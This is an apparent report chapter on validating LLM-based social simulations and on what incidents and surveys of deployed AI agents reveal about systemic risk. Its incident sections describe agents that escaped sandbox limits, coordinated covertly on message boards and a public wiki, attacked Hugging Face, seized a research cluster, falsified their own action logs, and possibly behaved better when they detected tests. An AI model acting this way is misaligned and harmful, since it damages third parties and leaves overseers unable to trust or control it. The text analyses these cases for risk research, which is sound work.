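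*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) traces agent-based modelling in social science to Thomas Schelling's models of segregation in the early 1970s. The method grew quickly in the 1990s but declined after 2010. Critics thought the agents' rules were too crude to represent people, and modellers often made them up without checking them against data. Other researchers could almost never replicate the models, and some published findings turned out to be caused by software bugs. Even a model that reproduces a real pattern shows only one way the pattern could arise, since different rules can lead to the same result.

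Language models seem to solve the first problem. The researcher writes a persona instead of choosing a threshold. The persona might be a 58-year-old shopkeeper who keeps all her savings at the bank. A program stores what the shopkeeper has seen and done, gives the language model the relevant memories and the latest news, and prompts it for a decision. The researcher still has to write the interaction rules, such as who acts when, and the environment, such as the network of acquaintances who pass on rumours.

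In *Generative Agents* (2023), 25 such characters lived in a virtual town called Smallville, where they kept daily routines and formed relationships. The paper tested the design by having 100 people compare characters' answers for believability. Believability is a weak test for a study of bank runs, because a believable simulated shopkeeper may still withdraw her money far more or less readily than real shopkeepers do.

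### Standing in for a person, or being the thing itself

Researchers need data on people to check a language model that plays a shopkeeper, because it has to behave as shopkeepers do. They don't need such data for a model that plays a bank's AI agent, because it is the kind of system the bank would use, and perhaps the very same model. Its mistakes in the simulation may therefore be mistakes it would make at the bank. The main doubt is whether the bank will use this version, with the same instructions and permissions.

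The same result can therefore be a flaw in one simulation and a discovery in another. If simulated shopkeepers panic only when their personas are written as bullet points, researchers learn nothing about real shopkeepers. But if AI agents panic only when their instructions are written that way, banks should know this before they write instructions for their own agents. A simulation of AI systemic risk usually needs both simulated people and AI agents, and a researcher has to judge them by different standards.

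### One persona in three layouts

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues tested how much the layout of a persona, such as the use of bullet points, can change a result. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing.

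Ye and colleagues had two copies of a language model play ten rounds of a game against each other, and ran each condition 30 times. The personas given to the models all described a strategic player who wants to maximise its own payoff, and differed only in format: a paragraph of plain prose, a descriptive bullet list, or a table. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, players given the bullet list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than players given the paragraph.

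Against a fixed program that always cooperated, GPT-5.2 earned 2 points more per round with the table layout than with the paragraph layout. Defecting against this program earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so 2 points is the largest possible difference. The model must have defected practically every time with the table and cooperated practically every time with the paragraph.

In October the same researchers published a larger study, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026). In it, GPT-5.2's cooperation rate was 98.2 per cent with the paragraph and 23.0 per cent with the bullet list. The study also compared the layout's effect when two models played each other to its average effect when a model played against four fixed programs.

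| Model | Change in cooperation between paragraph and bullet list (May) | How much larger the effect was between two models than against fixed programs (October) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76 points | 48 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 points | 46 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 points | 29 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | about 1 point | 9 points smaller |

In three of the four models, interaction made the effect of the layout much larger, probably because a player who defects once provokes the other to defect, so a small difference in the first round grows. Most validation studies test each simulated person alone, so they would miss this.

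DeepSeek's result does not make it a safe choice, because its largest difference across the three layouts in October was 7.7 points, and a model that behaves the same way under every layout may still behave unlike people. Because the models varied, checking only one or two of them could miss the problem. Other changes mattered less. Describing the choices in moral terms, as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other player, raised cooperation, while changing how the program displayed the game's history had little effect.

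These results may also explain some contradictions in earlier research. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, note that one study found language models overly forgiving in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, while another found that they never cooperated again after a betrayal. Both findings may be accurate for the models and instructions tested.

### An echo chamber that depends on its starting network

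The second case in the May study was a social network of 100 simulated users who debated whether governments should regulate advanced AI. Each user had a fixed opinion on a five-point scale and saw only posts from direct contacts. In each of 15 rounds, about 30 per cent of users became active and could post, repost, reply or do nothing. Ye and colleagues measured how much of the interaction was between users on the same side.

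In the network where contacts were least alike, 46 per cent of interactions were between users on the same side. When slightly more of the contacts shared an opinion, the figure rose to 54 per cent. A researcher using the first network would have concluded that users mostly talked to opponents, while one using the second would have reported an echo chamber. This sensitivity means that the finding applies only to some networks. It is less worrying than the effect of the layout, because the mix of contacts is a real feature of a society and can be measured.

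Layout also mattered in the October study. After GPT-5.2's personas were rewritten from bullet points to prose, the simulated users chose the same type of action 99.7 per cent of the time, but they chose the same person to repost or reply to only 55 per cent of the time. The sides also became less separate.

The two studies' results also conflict. In May, showing users more posts strengthened GPT-5.2's echo chamber, while making users active more often had no significant effect. In October it was the other way round. An audit of a simulation may therefore need repeating as much as the simulation itself. Both studies kept opinions fixed, so they cannot show whether such a network would polarise people.

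### An audit before a claim

Ye and colleagues turned these lessons into an audit scheme called TRAILS, which separates changes to the simulated society from changes to how the researcher describes it to the language model. Changes to the society cover eight areas, including the choice of model, the agents' memories, the network and the population size. Changes to the description cover five, including layout, wording and the order of instructions. A finding about people should hold under any reasonable change of description. If it fails when the society changes, the researcher should say in which societies it holds.

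The researcher first states the claim and decides which changes ought to affect it. Before seeing any results, they should record which changes they will test and how they will judge whether the claim still holds. They then report the effects and label the claim robust, limited in scope, dependent on implementation, or inconclusive.

How thorough the audit has to be depends on how strong the claim is:

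- An exploratory claim, that something could happen, needs evidence that it does not come from a single prompt, model or random run.
- A claim about causes, for example that a recommendation system drives polarisation, needs tests of the other parts of the simulation that might produce the same result.
- A claim about policy needs the most evidence, because officials may read a simulated effect as a prediction.

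One objection is that this testing takes too much computation. With two options in each of the 13 areas, there are 8,192 combinations. The echo chamber simulation takes about 450 decisions per run and 30 runs per condition, so testing every combination would require some 110 million decisions. Changing one area at a time needs only 14 versions and about 190,000 decisions, but it misses effects that appear only in combination. Ye and colleagues recommend concentrating on the areas most likely to affect the claim and stating which ones were left out.

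Another objection is that every method, including experiments on people, is sensitive to its set-up. Ye and colleagues agree, but reply that other fields have developed routine checks for this and language-model simulations need their own. That is a fair reply, but an audit can only rule claims out, because a simulation can give the same wrong answer in all 8,192 versions.

### Resembling people, and differing as people do

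Checking a simulation against reality is called validation, and Larooij and Törnberg call it "the central challenge" in the title of the 2026 journal version of their review. They found that many studies judged their simulations only by whether the behaviour looked believable, and that even the most rigorous studies did not adequately show that the output was accurate enough for its purpose.

They expect language models to make validation harder, for three reasons. Nobody can trace why a model gave an answer, and it may give a different one next time. Models tend to exaggerate group stereotypes, and may repeat events from their training data instead of generating new ones. They can also invent facts, so that a simulated person "remembers" something that never happened. Hand-written rules have none of these problems and are easy to inspect, but a made-up rule may still be wrong.

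Wu, Peng and colleagues focus on a more specific fault, the drift towards an "average persona". Training rewards a language model for predicting common expressions, so rare views and odd behaviour tend to disappear. In a game where players try to guess two thirds of the average guess, GPT-4 chose the numbers most popular among people, such as 33 and 50, and chose less popular numbers much less often than people do.

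A simulation with too little variety can hide a danger or exaggerate it, even when it gets the average right. In the depositor example, thresholds ran from 0 to 99, with an average of 49.5, and everyone withdrew. If a language model reproduced that average but spread the thresholds only from 25 to 74, nobody would withdraw unprompted and there would be no run. With a much lower average, the same lack of variety could instead make nearly everyone withdraw at once.

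Wu, Peng and colleagues reviewed 21 prominent simulation studies. Fourteen compared their results with human data or published findings. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the variety, and most of those nine found that simulated agents varied less than people do. Sensitivity checks were more common, with 20 of the 21 studies varying some part of their set-up, though many varied only one. When agents vary too little, Wu, Peng and colleagues advise researchers to make claims only about broad collective patterns, not about exact proportions or individual histories.

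### What simulated people get right

The best-known evidence that language models can simulate people accurately comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and a language model then answered survey questions in each person's place. In the 2024 version of the study, the simulations matched people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later.

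In November 2026 Park and colleagues revised the study using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives its accuracy on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

| Who or what gives the answer | Matches the person's first answer |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample, every time | 59.3% |
| Simulation given age, sex and other demographic facts | 60.4% |
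| Simulation given the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

On the study's best-known measure, the best of these simulations scores about 92 per cent (72.8 divided by 79.5), but always guessing the most common answer would score 75 per cent. The simulation therefore achieves about two thirds of the possible improvement over that guess, which is impressive, but less so than it looks from the 92 per cent score. Simulations are usually given only demographic facts, and these do barely better than the guess.

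The interviews and surveys also closed 57 per cent of the gap in variety between demographic simulations and real people. But they did not help with games played for real money, where the average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey answers and 0.27 without them, compared with 0.21 for people repeating the games. The simulated players also stayed closer than people to the choice that earns the most. This seriously limits their use in research on bank runs, which depend on how people act when their own money is at stake.

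Later work points in a similar direction. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that another set of simulated individuals reached about 88 per cent of people's own consistency, but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a small system, able to run on a laptop, that got the direction of differences between groups right 84 per cent of the time. (An answer that predicted no difference counted as half right.)

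Language models may simulate a person better from examples of their past behaviour than from a description of them. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) asked small language models to predict real users' next comments. The models did better when given up to 29 of a user's earlier replies than when given a biography that another model had written from those replies. In Luxembourgish, further training on users' comments improved the style of the predictions but moved their meaning further from what the users had written.

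These studies mostly compare single answers. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 85 per cent figure covers questionnaires and tasks, not how a simulated person behaves in conversation or over time. But a society consists of repeated interactions, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments interaction multiplied small errors.

### An epidemic with people who react

Simulated people could be especially useful to epidemic modellers, because many of the modellers' errors during COVID-19 came from changes in behaviour. *The Epi-LLM Framework* (Ferencz, Keeling and colleagues, June 2026), by an Oxford-led team, adds language models to a standard epidemic simulation to decide each day whether each simulated person goes into quarantine. The team based the simulated people on surveys of participants who had played an epidemic game on their phones at the American University of Iraq-Baghdad.

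In the game, a day in quarantine earns 5 points and carries no risk of infection. A day outside earns 10 or 15 points, depending on the player's group, but a player who dies loses everything. Ferencz and colleagues ran the game for 15 days with four language models. With every model, the simulated people went into quarantine as the disease spread, which lowered the peak of the epidemic. An epidemic model with fixed behaviour would not have shown this effect.

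Simulated people who thought the disease was more serious went into quarantine more often, as human players did. Health beliefs explained only a little of the behaviour, scoring 0.055 for the language models and 0.072 for the people, where 0 means no explanatory power. These similar scores do not show that the two groups behaved alike, since both could be hard to predict for different reasons. The language models also did not reproduce a subtler pattern among the human players, whose health beliefs changed how much the cost of quarantine put them off.

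Telling the models that they were in China, Iraq, Kenya or the United Kingdom made no significant difference. In all four cases, between 96 and 98 per cent of the population eventually caught the disease. This suggests that naming a country in the prompt may not be enough to simulate it, although the prompt contained nothing about local attitudes or trust in government.

Ferencz and colleagues ran the main comparison only once per language model, so they cannot tell whether differences between the models are due to chance. When they repeated identical decisions ten times, Llama 3 nearly always made the same choice, but Nemotron was consistent only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The framework is a promising way to explore how behaviour and disease affect each other, but its numbers are not ready for use in planning.

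### Four uses, from games to forecasts

*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) sorts the uses of such simulations into four tiers. The table adds a possible example of each tier from AI systemic risk.

| Use | Judgement of Taillandier and colleagues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Games and participatory exercises | Valuable, with safeguards against invented facts | Language models play customers and journalists in a bank's crisis drill |
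| Exploring ideas | Acceptable if the pattern survives new random runs, rewording and a change of model, and if data could prove it wrong | Looking for ways in which an AI failure might cause a bank run |
| Explaining causes | Acceptable only if the language model is one part of a simulation with explicit rules, and explains more than simple rules would | Testing whether shared AI advice or shared news causes the run |
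| Precise forecasts | Not supported for language models acting freely | Predicting what share of depositors will withdraw |

They also warn of "physics washing", in which a rigorous simulation of roads, payments or disease lends credibility to simulated people whose behaviour nobody has checked. The Oxford framework could mislead readers this way, since its epidemic equations are much better established than its quarantine decisions.

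Taillandier and colleagues are stricter about policy claims than Ye and colleagues, who would allow them after the most demanding audit. The stricter view seems right for simulated people, because robust results do not show that the people are realistic. It is less obviously right for simulated AI agents, because a bank that tests the exact model it uses, with the same instructions and tools, may reasonably estimate how often that model will issue a particular order.

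### A simulation that checks itself

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, by Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), is an example of careful exploratory work. In October 2026 they simulated the market around AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Six AI developers, a regulator and four types of investor made monthly decisions over 40 simulated months, and 51 groups of consumers chose among the products.

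Keeping test questions secret made benchmark scores a better guide to how satisfied users will be for 10 of 13 benchmarks, but made scores more misleading for the other three. Secret questions may reward a slightly different mix of skills from the published ones. For example, if a secret medical test gives more credit for general reasoning, in which the models are already strong, scores rise even though the models are no more useful to doctors.

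Dave and colleagues took several precautions that other researchers could copy:

- They used language models only for institutions, such as a developer's strategy team, and wrote explicit rules for consumers. This avoided the problem of simulating a varied public, though it left them with rules that are partly their own judgement.
- They built a second version in which simple rules made every decision. The two versions agreed on the direction of the effect for 12 of the 13 benchmarks.
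- They ran a version in which the questions were secret but rewarded the same skills. Each benchmark then became more misleading in 40 to 70 per cent of runs, roughly what chance would produce.
- They repeated the work with models from two developers, and labelled each assumption according to whether data supported it or they had simply chosen it.

The agreement between the two versions makes the finding more credible, but it also means the language models were hardly needed to produce it. Both versions use the same scoring rules, so their agreement does not test those rules. Starting with a different set of benchmarks also changed which ones became more misleading. Dave and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis to test on real leaderboards, and the evidence does not support a stronger claim.

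### When the society contains AI

A society that includes AI agents is harder to simulate than one made up only of people, partly because the agents' behaviour can change with each new model. Wu, Peng and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 2 was very cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while its successor, Llama 3, was much more exploitative. A simulation of AI agents is therefore more like a safety inspection than a lasting scientific result, and researchers need to repeat it when the model changes. They can do so only if they keep the complete set-up, and comparing new results with old ones is easier if the old model's weights are public.

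Second, the same model may be both the research tool and the thing being studied. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether ten banks' AI agents would sell at the same time, and has one model play all ten. If the real banks use four different models, the simulation exaggerates how similar their agents are. If the same model also plays the customers and judges the outcome, its blind spots may affect every part of the study. Wu, Peng and colleagues criticise studies that treat a model's explanation of its own decisions as evidence of how a society works. It helps to use different models for different roles, and to replace the judge with a count of payments or sales.

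Third, models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Ferencz and colleagues suspect that their simulated people may have guessed that the aim was to limit infection, or may have gone into quarantine because their training favours responsible answers. Either would make the simulated public more obedient than a real one. The danger is greater in simulations of AI agents, because an agent that behaves well only under observation would make the whole system look safer than it is. Dave and colleagues wrote their prompts in the everyday language of each role and left out terms that would reveal the simulation. A more direct check would be to run the same scenario with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the results. Even then, the difference would give only a lower limit on the effect of detecting a test, since a model might recognise both versions as tests.

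Fourth, people adapt to AI. Staff who rely on an agent may lose the skill to do its work themselves, as Meng and Chen assume in their market model, and customers may learn to distrust it after one failure. Language models learn about people from text, much of which describes life before AI agents were common. Surveys and interviews can supply newer information, but they record how people behave now, and publishing a simulation may change that behavior.

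Finally, no past data exist for a society full of AI agents. Park and colleagues could compare each simulated person with a real one, but there is no record of failures among a thousand connected agents to compare with a simulated failure. Researchers can still validate parts of a simulation by comparing simulated customers with customers in a small experiment, and simulated agents with the logs of deployed ones. They can also publish a prediction of what will happen when a company connects its next fifty agents, before the company does so. If the prediction turned out wrong, that would be a good reason not to use the simulation for a thousand agents, though a correct prediction would not prove that the simulation is right at that larger scale.

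## What incidents and surveys of deployed AI show

An accident in July 2026 produced one very large set of logs that researchers can use to compare simulated AI agents with real ones. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

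Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI, with access to more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

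### How the July attack grew

Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code as proof. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and many tried an internal store of software packages that all the agents could use. They noticed traces of other agents there. On 8 July one agent left a request for help in the store, and 53 agents had posted messages within three hours.

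They soon worked out how to generate the secret codes without breaking into anything, and could have submitted them for full marks. But they had read the test's public description and expected a grader to check how they had obtained the codes. They spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had never installed.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and early the next day it took data from the company's servers. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent by the afternoon. Many agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, the day agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

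### What is known about motive and spread

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for answers. Timing may explain the difference, since agents that already had their codes no longer needed answers. Many agents also put the group's work ahead of their own, for example by volunteering for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks.

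There is good evidence that agents influenced each other. One agent wrote that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but did so after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Influence was also uneven. One agent sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it.

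But common exposure also played a part. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on the same research model, and many faced the same kind of impossible task. The founder of the main message board did not know that another had appeared about five hours earlier. Two agents also seem to have invented private mailboxes independently. Some behaviour that looks like contagion may therefore be many copies of one model reaching the same idea separately.

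It is fairly clear that agents found the board through the package store, which showed them each other's activity. It is less clear why they started using the board to communicate. OpenAI believes the habit carried over from training in which some agents were allowed to work together, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the model's training. It is also not known what share of the agents that saw the board ignored it, though OpenAI quotes some that read about the attack and declined to join.

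The records are flawed because agents had falsified part of the log of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently as small tests. The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5 per cent of the agents involved. They found no sign that it lied to them but could not rule it out.

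### The public wiki

OpenAI found that an agent had used the package store to ask others for a missing file on 12 May, before the July board appeared. A day earlier, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had begun writing on DseWiki, an obscure German programming wiki. They were answering timed questions about US statistics, and noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* reports that their instructions did not mention other agents. The researchers who discovered the episode, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, say the agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it.

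The agents posted about 18,000 messages, in which they shared answers and ways around their restrictions. According to Willison, they noticed a moderator deleting pages in alphabetical order and made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. Most of the activity stopped on 22 June. The number of agents is uncertain, partly because an agent could have used more than one name. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 3,700 names, while the published dataset has 3,103, according to TechSpot.

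The two episodes involved different tasks, which makes it harder to dismiss the July attack as a quirk of one test. Both involved the same developer's models, which may share much of their training, but other models have behaved similarly. Steptoe reports that in tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), separate runs, mostly of Anthropic's Mythos 5, used a public code repository as a message board.

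### The flash crash of 2010

Much simpler programs had already shown how automated systems can make trouble worse. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulate US share and futures trading, published a joint reconstruction that September.

According to the regulators, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 stock index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2.32 pm, when traders were already nervous. Its program aimed to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their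 combined holdings rose by only about 200. These resales raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although there were few real buyers.

The futures fell more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. An automatic safeguard then stopped futures trading for five seconds, after which the price steadied and rose. Meanwhile, many automated traders had withdrawn from the market in individual shares, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60 per cent away from what they had been moments earlier.

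Each of these programs followed a rule that made sense alone, but the fall grew because the programs reacted to each other's trades. They didn't have to share a model or make the same mistake for this to happen. The five-second stop is also some evidence for trading halts, which Meng and Chen's simulation gave some reason to doubt, though prices might have recovered without the stop.

The regulators had detailed trading records but still took almost five months to explain the crash, and their account was incomplete. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and said this had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year, but people still disagree about how much his orders contributed.

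### How much freedom financial firms give their agents

The market experiments with AI investors assume that the AI makes the trades. To see how common this is, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, surveyed 196 firms for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The table gives the answers of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, as reported in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Firms could report more than one kind of agent.

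| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within set rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

Two per cent of 105 firms is about two firms. At most 9 per cent used agents, or planned to within a year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. Drawing on the Financial Times, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades. The experiments therefore describe a possible future more than the present.

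This is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. The survey counted all firms equally, but ten firms accounted for 43 per cent of the AI systems reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). One large bank that gave its agents more freedom could matter more than dozens of small firms. The categories also record who is allowed to decide, which may differ from who decides in practice. If traders at ten banks nearly always accept the same model's advice, they may sell together even though a person approves every order.

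The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the results describe only the firms that took part. In a global survey described by Burges Salmon, just over half of financial firms were experimenting with agents and about 21 per cent had moved beyond pilots. These figures may differ from the British 80 per cent because of timing, definitions or which firms chose to answer.

### Shared suppliers and shared financing

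Dependence on the same suppliers is already much more widespread than autonomous AI. Outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35 per cent in 2024. Of the relationships that firms reported with cloud and computing providers, 79 per cent were with the three largest. The equivalent figure for suppliers of access to AI models was 54 per cent. Only a minority of firms had tested a plan for leaving a supplier.

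The 79 per cent does not measure how many firms would stop working if a provider failed. Suppose 90 firms use only three providers. If each firm depends on a single provider, and each provider serves 30 firms, one provider's failure stops 30 firms. If each firm uses all three and can switch between them, one provider's failure may stop none. The three providers account for 100 per cent of the relationships in both cases.

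Financing creates another shared exposure. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that it makes stress more likely to spread from one part of the financial system to another. In circular financing, for example, a chip maker might invest 10 billion dollars in an AI company, which spends the money on the chip maker's chips. If the AI company then fails, the chip maker loses its investment and a customer, and a bank that lent to both may have two bad loans. Investors' expectations of AI earnings swung repeatedly in the months before the report, but the Bank found that trouble had spread little between markets and that the British financial system had been resilient.

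### Why incidents do not give a rate

The July incident fits the finding by Wu and colleagues that agents are more likely to adopt an unsafe plan than to start one. Wijk and colleagues identified two boards that arose independently on 8 July among tens of thousands of agents. When the attack began, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the main board for at least four hours quickly joined in.

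However, these figures exaggerate the contrast. Once a board exists, an agent that might have started one can join it instead, so founders look rarer than they otherwise would. The 533 agents were also already cooperating against the rules, which probably made them more willing to join than a new agent would be.

A single incident is also weak evidence of how often to expect another. If a type of incident happens once in a year and the underlying rate is constant, the usual 95 per cent range for that rate runs from about one every 40 years to more than five a year.

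Counts of published incidents can mislead because publication is selective. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack within two days of making the connection, but NDTV reported that it had known about the wiki incident for weeks before outsiders published their findings in September. Suppose there are 10 serious incidents and 100 minor ones, and the public learns of nine serious ones and five minor ones. Serious incidents would then make up nearly two thirds of known incidents but only 9 per cent of all incidents. Databases can also introduce errors. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident monitor, combines the wiki and Hugging Face incidents, so a researcher counting entries could count two incidents as one.

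For AISI's tests, at least, the total number of runs is known. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 per cent. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent range would be roughly 4 to 15 per cent, but agents in different runs had left each other notes. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had also given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. Such conditions can affect the results. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise the company's infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

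### Records that would help

Better records could supply many of the numbers that the models now assume.

| Record | What researchers could estimate from it |
|---|---|
| How many agents ran, for how long and on what tasks | How often agents start unsafe behaviour |
| What each agent read from other agents, and what it did next | How many others an agent reaches, and what share adopt its plan |
| When an affected agent stopped, and why | How quickly agents recover |
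| Near misses | How often trouble starts, and how often safeguards stop it |
| Which trades AI proposed, with which model, and whether a person changed them | How similarly firms' AI systems trade |
| Which suppliers each important system needs, and how long replacing them took in a test | What a shared failure would cost |

Contact logs, in the second row, are essential because simple counts can mislead. The number of agents posting on the July board rose from one to 53 in three hours, doubling about every half hour. It reached only 76 in the next three hours, a doubling time of nearly six hours. Much of the later growth came when OpenAI launched new batches of agents, so no single growth rate describes the outbreak. A log of what each agent read would also include agents that saw the board and did nothing.

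OpenAI also had a near miss. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access, but the people who handled a package store outage in July did not grasp the significance. According to The Legal 500, the FCA has said its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. The number of reports will probably rise at first simply because firms start reporting, so the regulator will also need to know how many agents firms are running.

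Developers and firms will have to keep these logs where agents cannot alter them. In July the agents falsified entries in their transcripts to deceive an automated grader, and the entries that Wijk and colleagues found were easy to spot. An agent that falsified its log more skilfully could make an outbreak look smaller than it was, and researchers who fitted a model to that log would underestimate how fast such behaviour spreads.

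## Scenarios and risk estimates built from expert judgement

Even perfect logs would cover only the AI systems people already use. A government that wants to prepare for the systems of 2030 has no data about them and no model it can trust, so it has to ask experts. They can answer with one detailed story, a set of contrasting futures, or a chain of steps with a probability for each.

### AI 2027, a story with dates

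*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that leads the race to build advanced AI. During 2027 its AI systems take over its programming and then its research, and end up far more capable than people. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending. The AI Futures Project, run by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, produced the story.

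The team wrote the story one period at a time through to the end, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the roles of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. They also made separate forecasts of the main steps, such as when AI would outdo the best human programmers and how fast progress would go after that. FutureSearch (2025), which helped write the programming forecast, expected that step to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. Because a story can use only one date for each step, it can't show such a disagreement the way a range of dates can.

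The year in the title was the team's most likely single year, which is easily confused with the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 12 per cent in 2029 and 10 per cent in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80 per cent chance that the event comes later, and the cumulative chance does not pass 50 per cent until 2030.

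The story contains many dated figures, so people can check it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expressed the result as a pace, where 65 per cent means that 65 days of progress in the story took 100 days in reality. The table gives some of the figures behind their grade, plus one for September 2026 from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

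| Claim | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Best score on a programming test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| First AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace in February 2026 and raised this to about 75 per cent in July. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated 70 to 90 per cent. These are good results for such an aggressive scenario, but they depend on the method of calculation. The February figure averaged over categories of prediction, whereas averaging over individual predictions would have given 75 per cent. The length of coding task that AI could usually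 complete grew at 104 per cent of the pace in the team's own model, but at only 66 per cent of the pace on its published graph, which contained an error. The team graded its own work, but it published the predictions and outcomes so that others could check.

The team's forecasts have moved further than these grades. Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and to November 2027 in August. Eli Lifland used the same basic model with different inputs, and his median in August was January 2030, with an 80 per cent range of 2027 to 2070.

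In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the story. The whole team now expects AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up this large by November.

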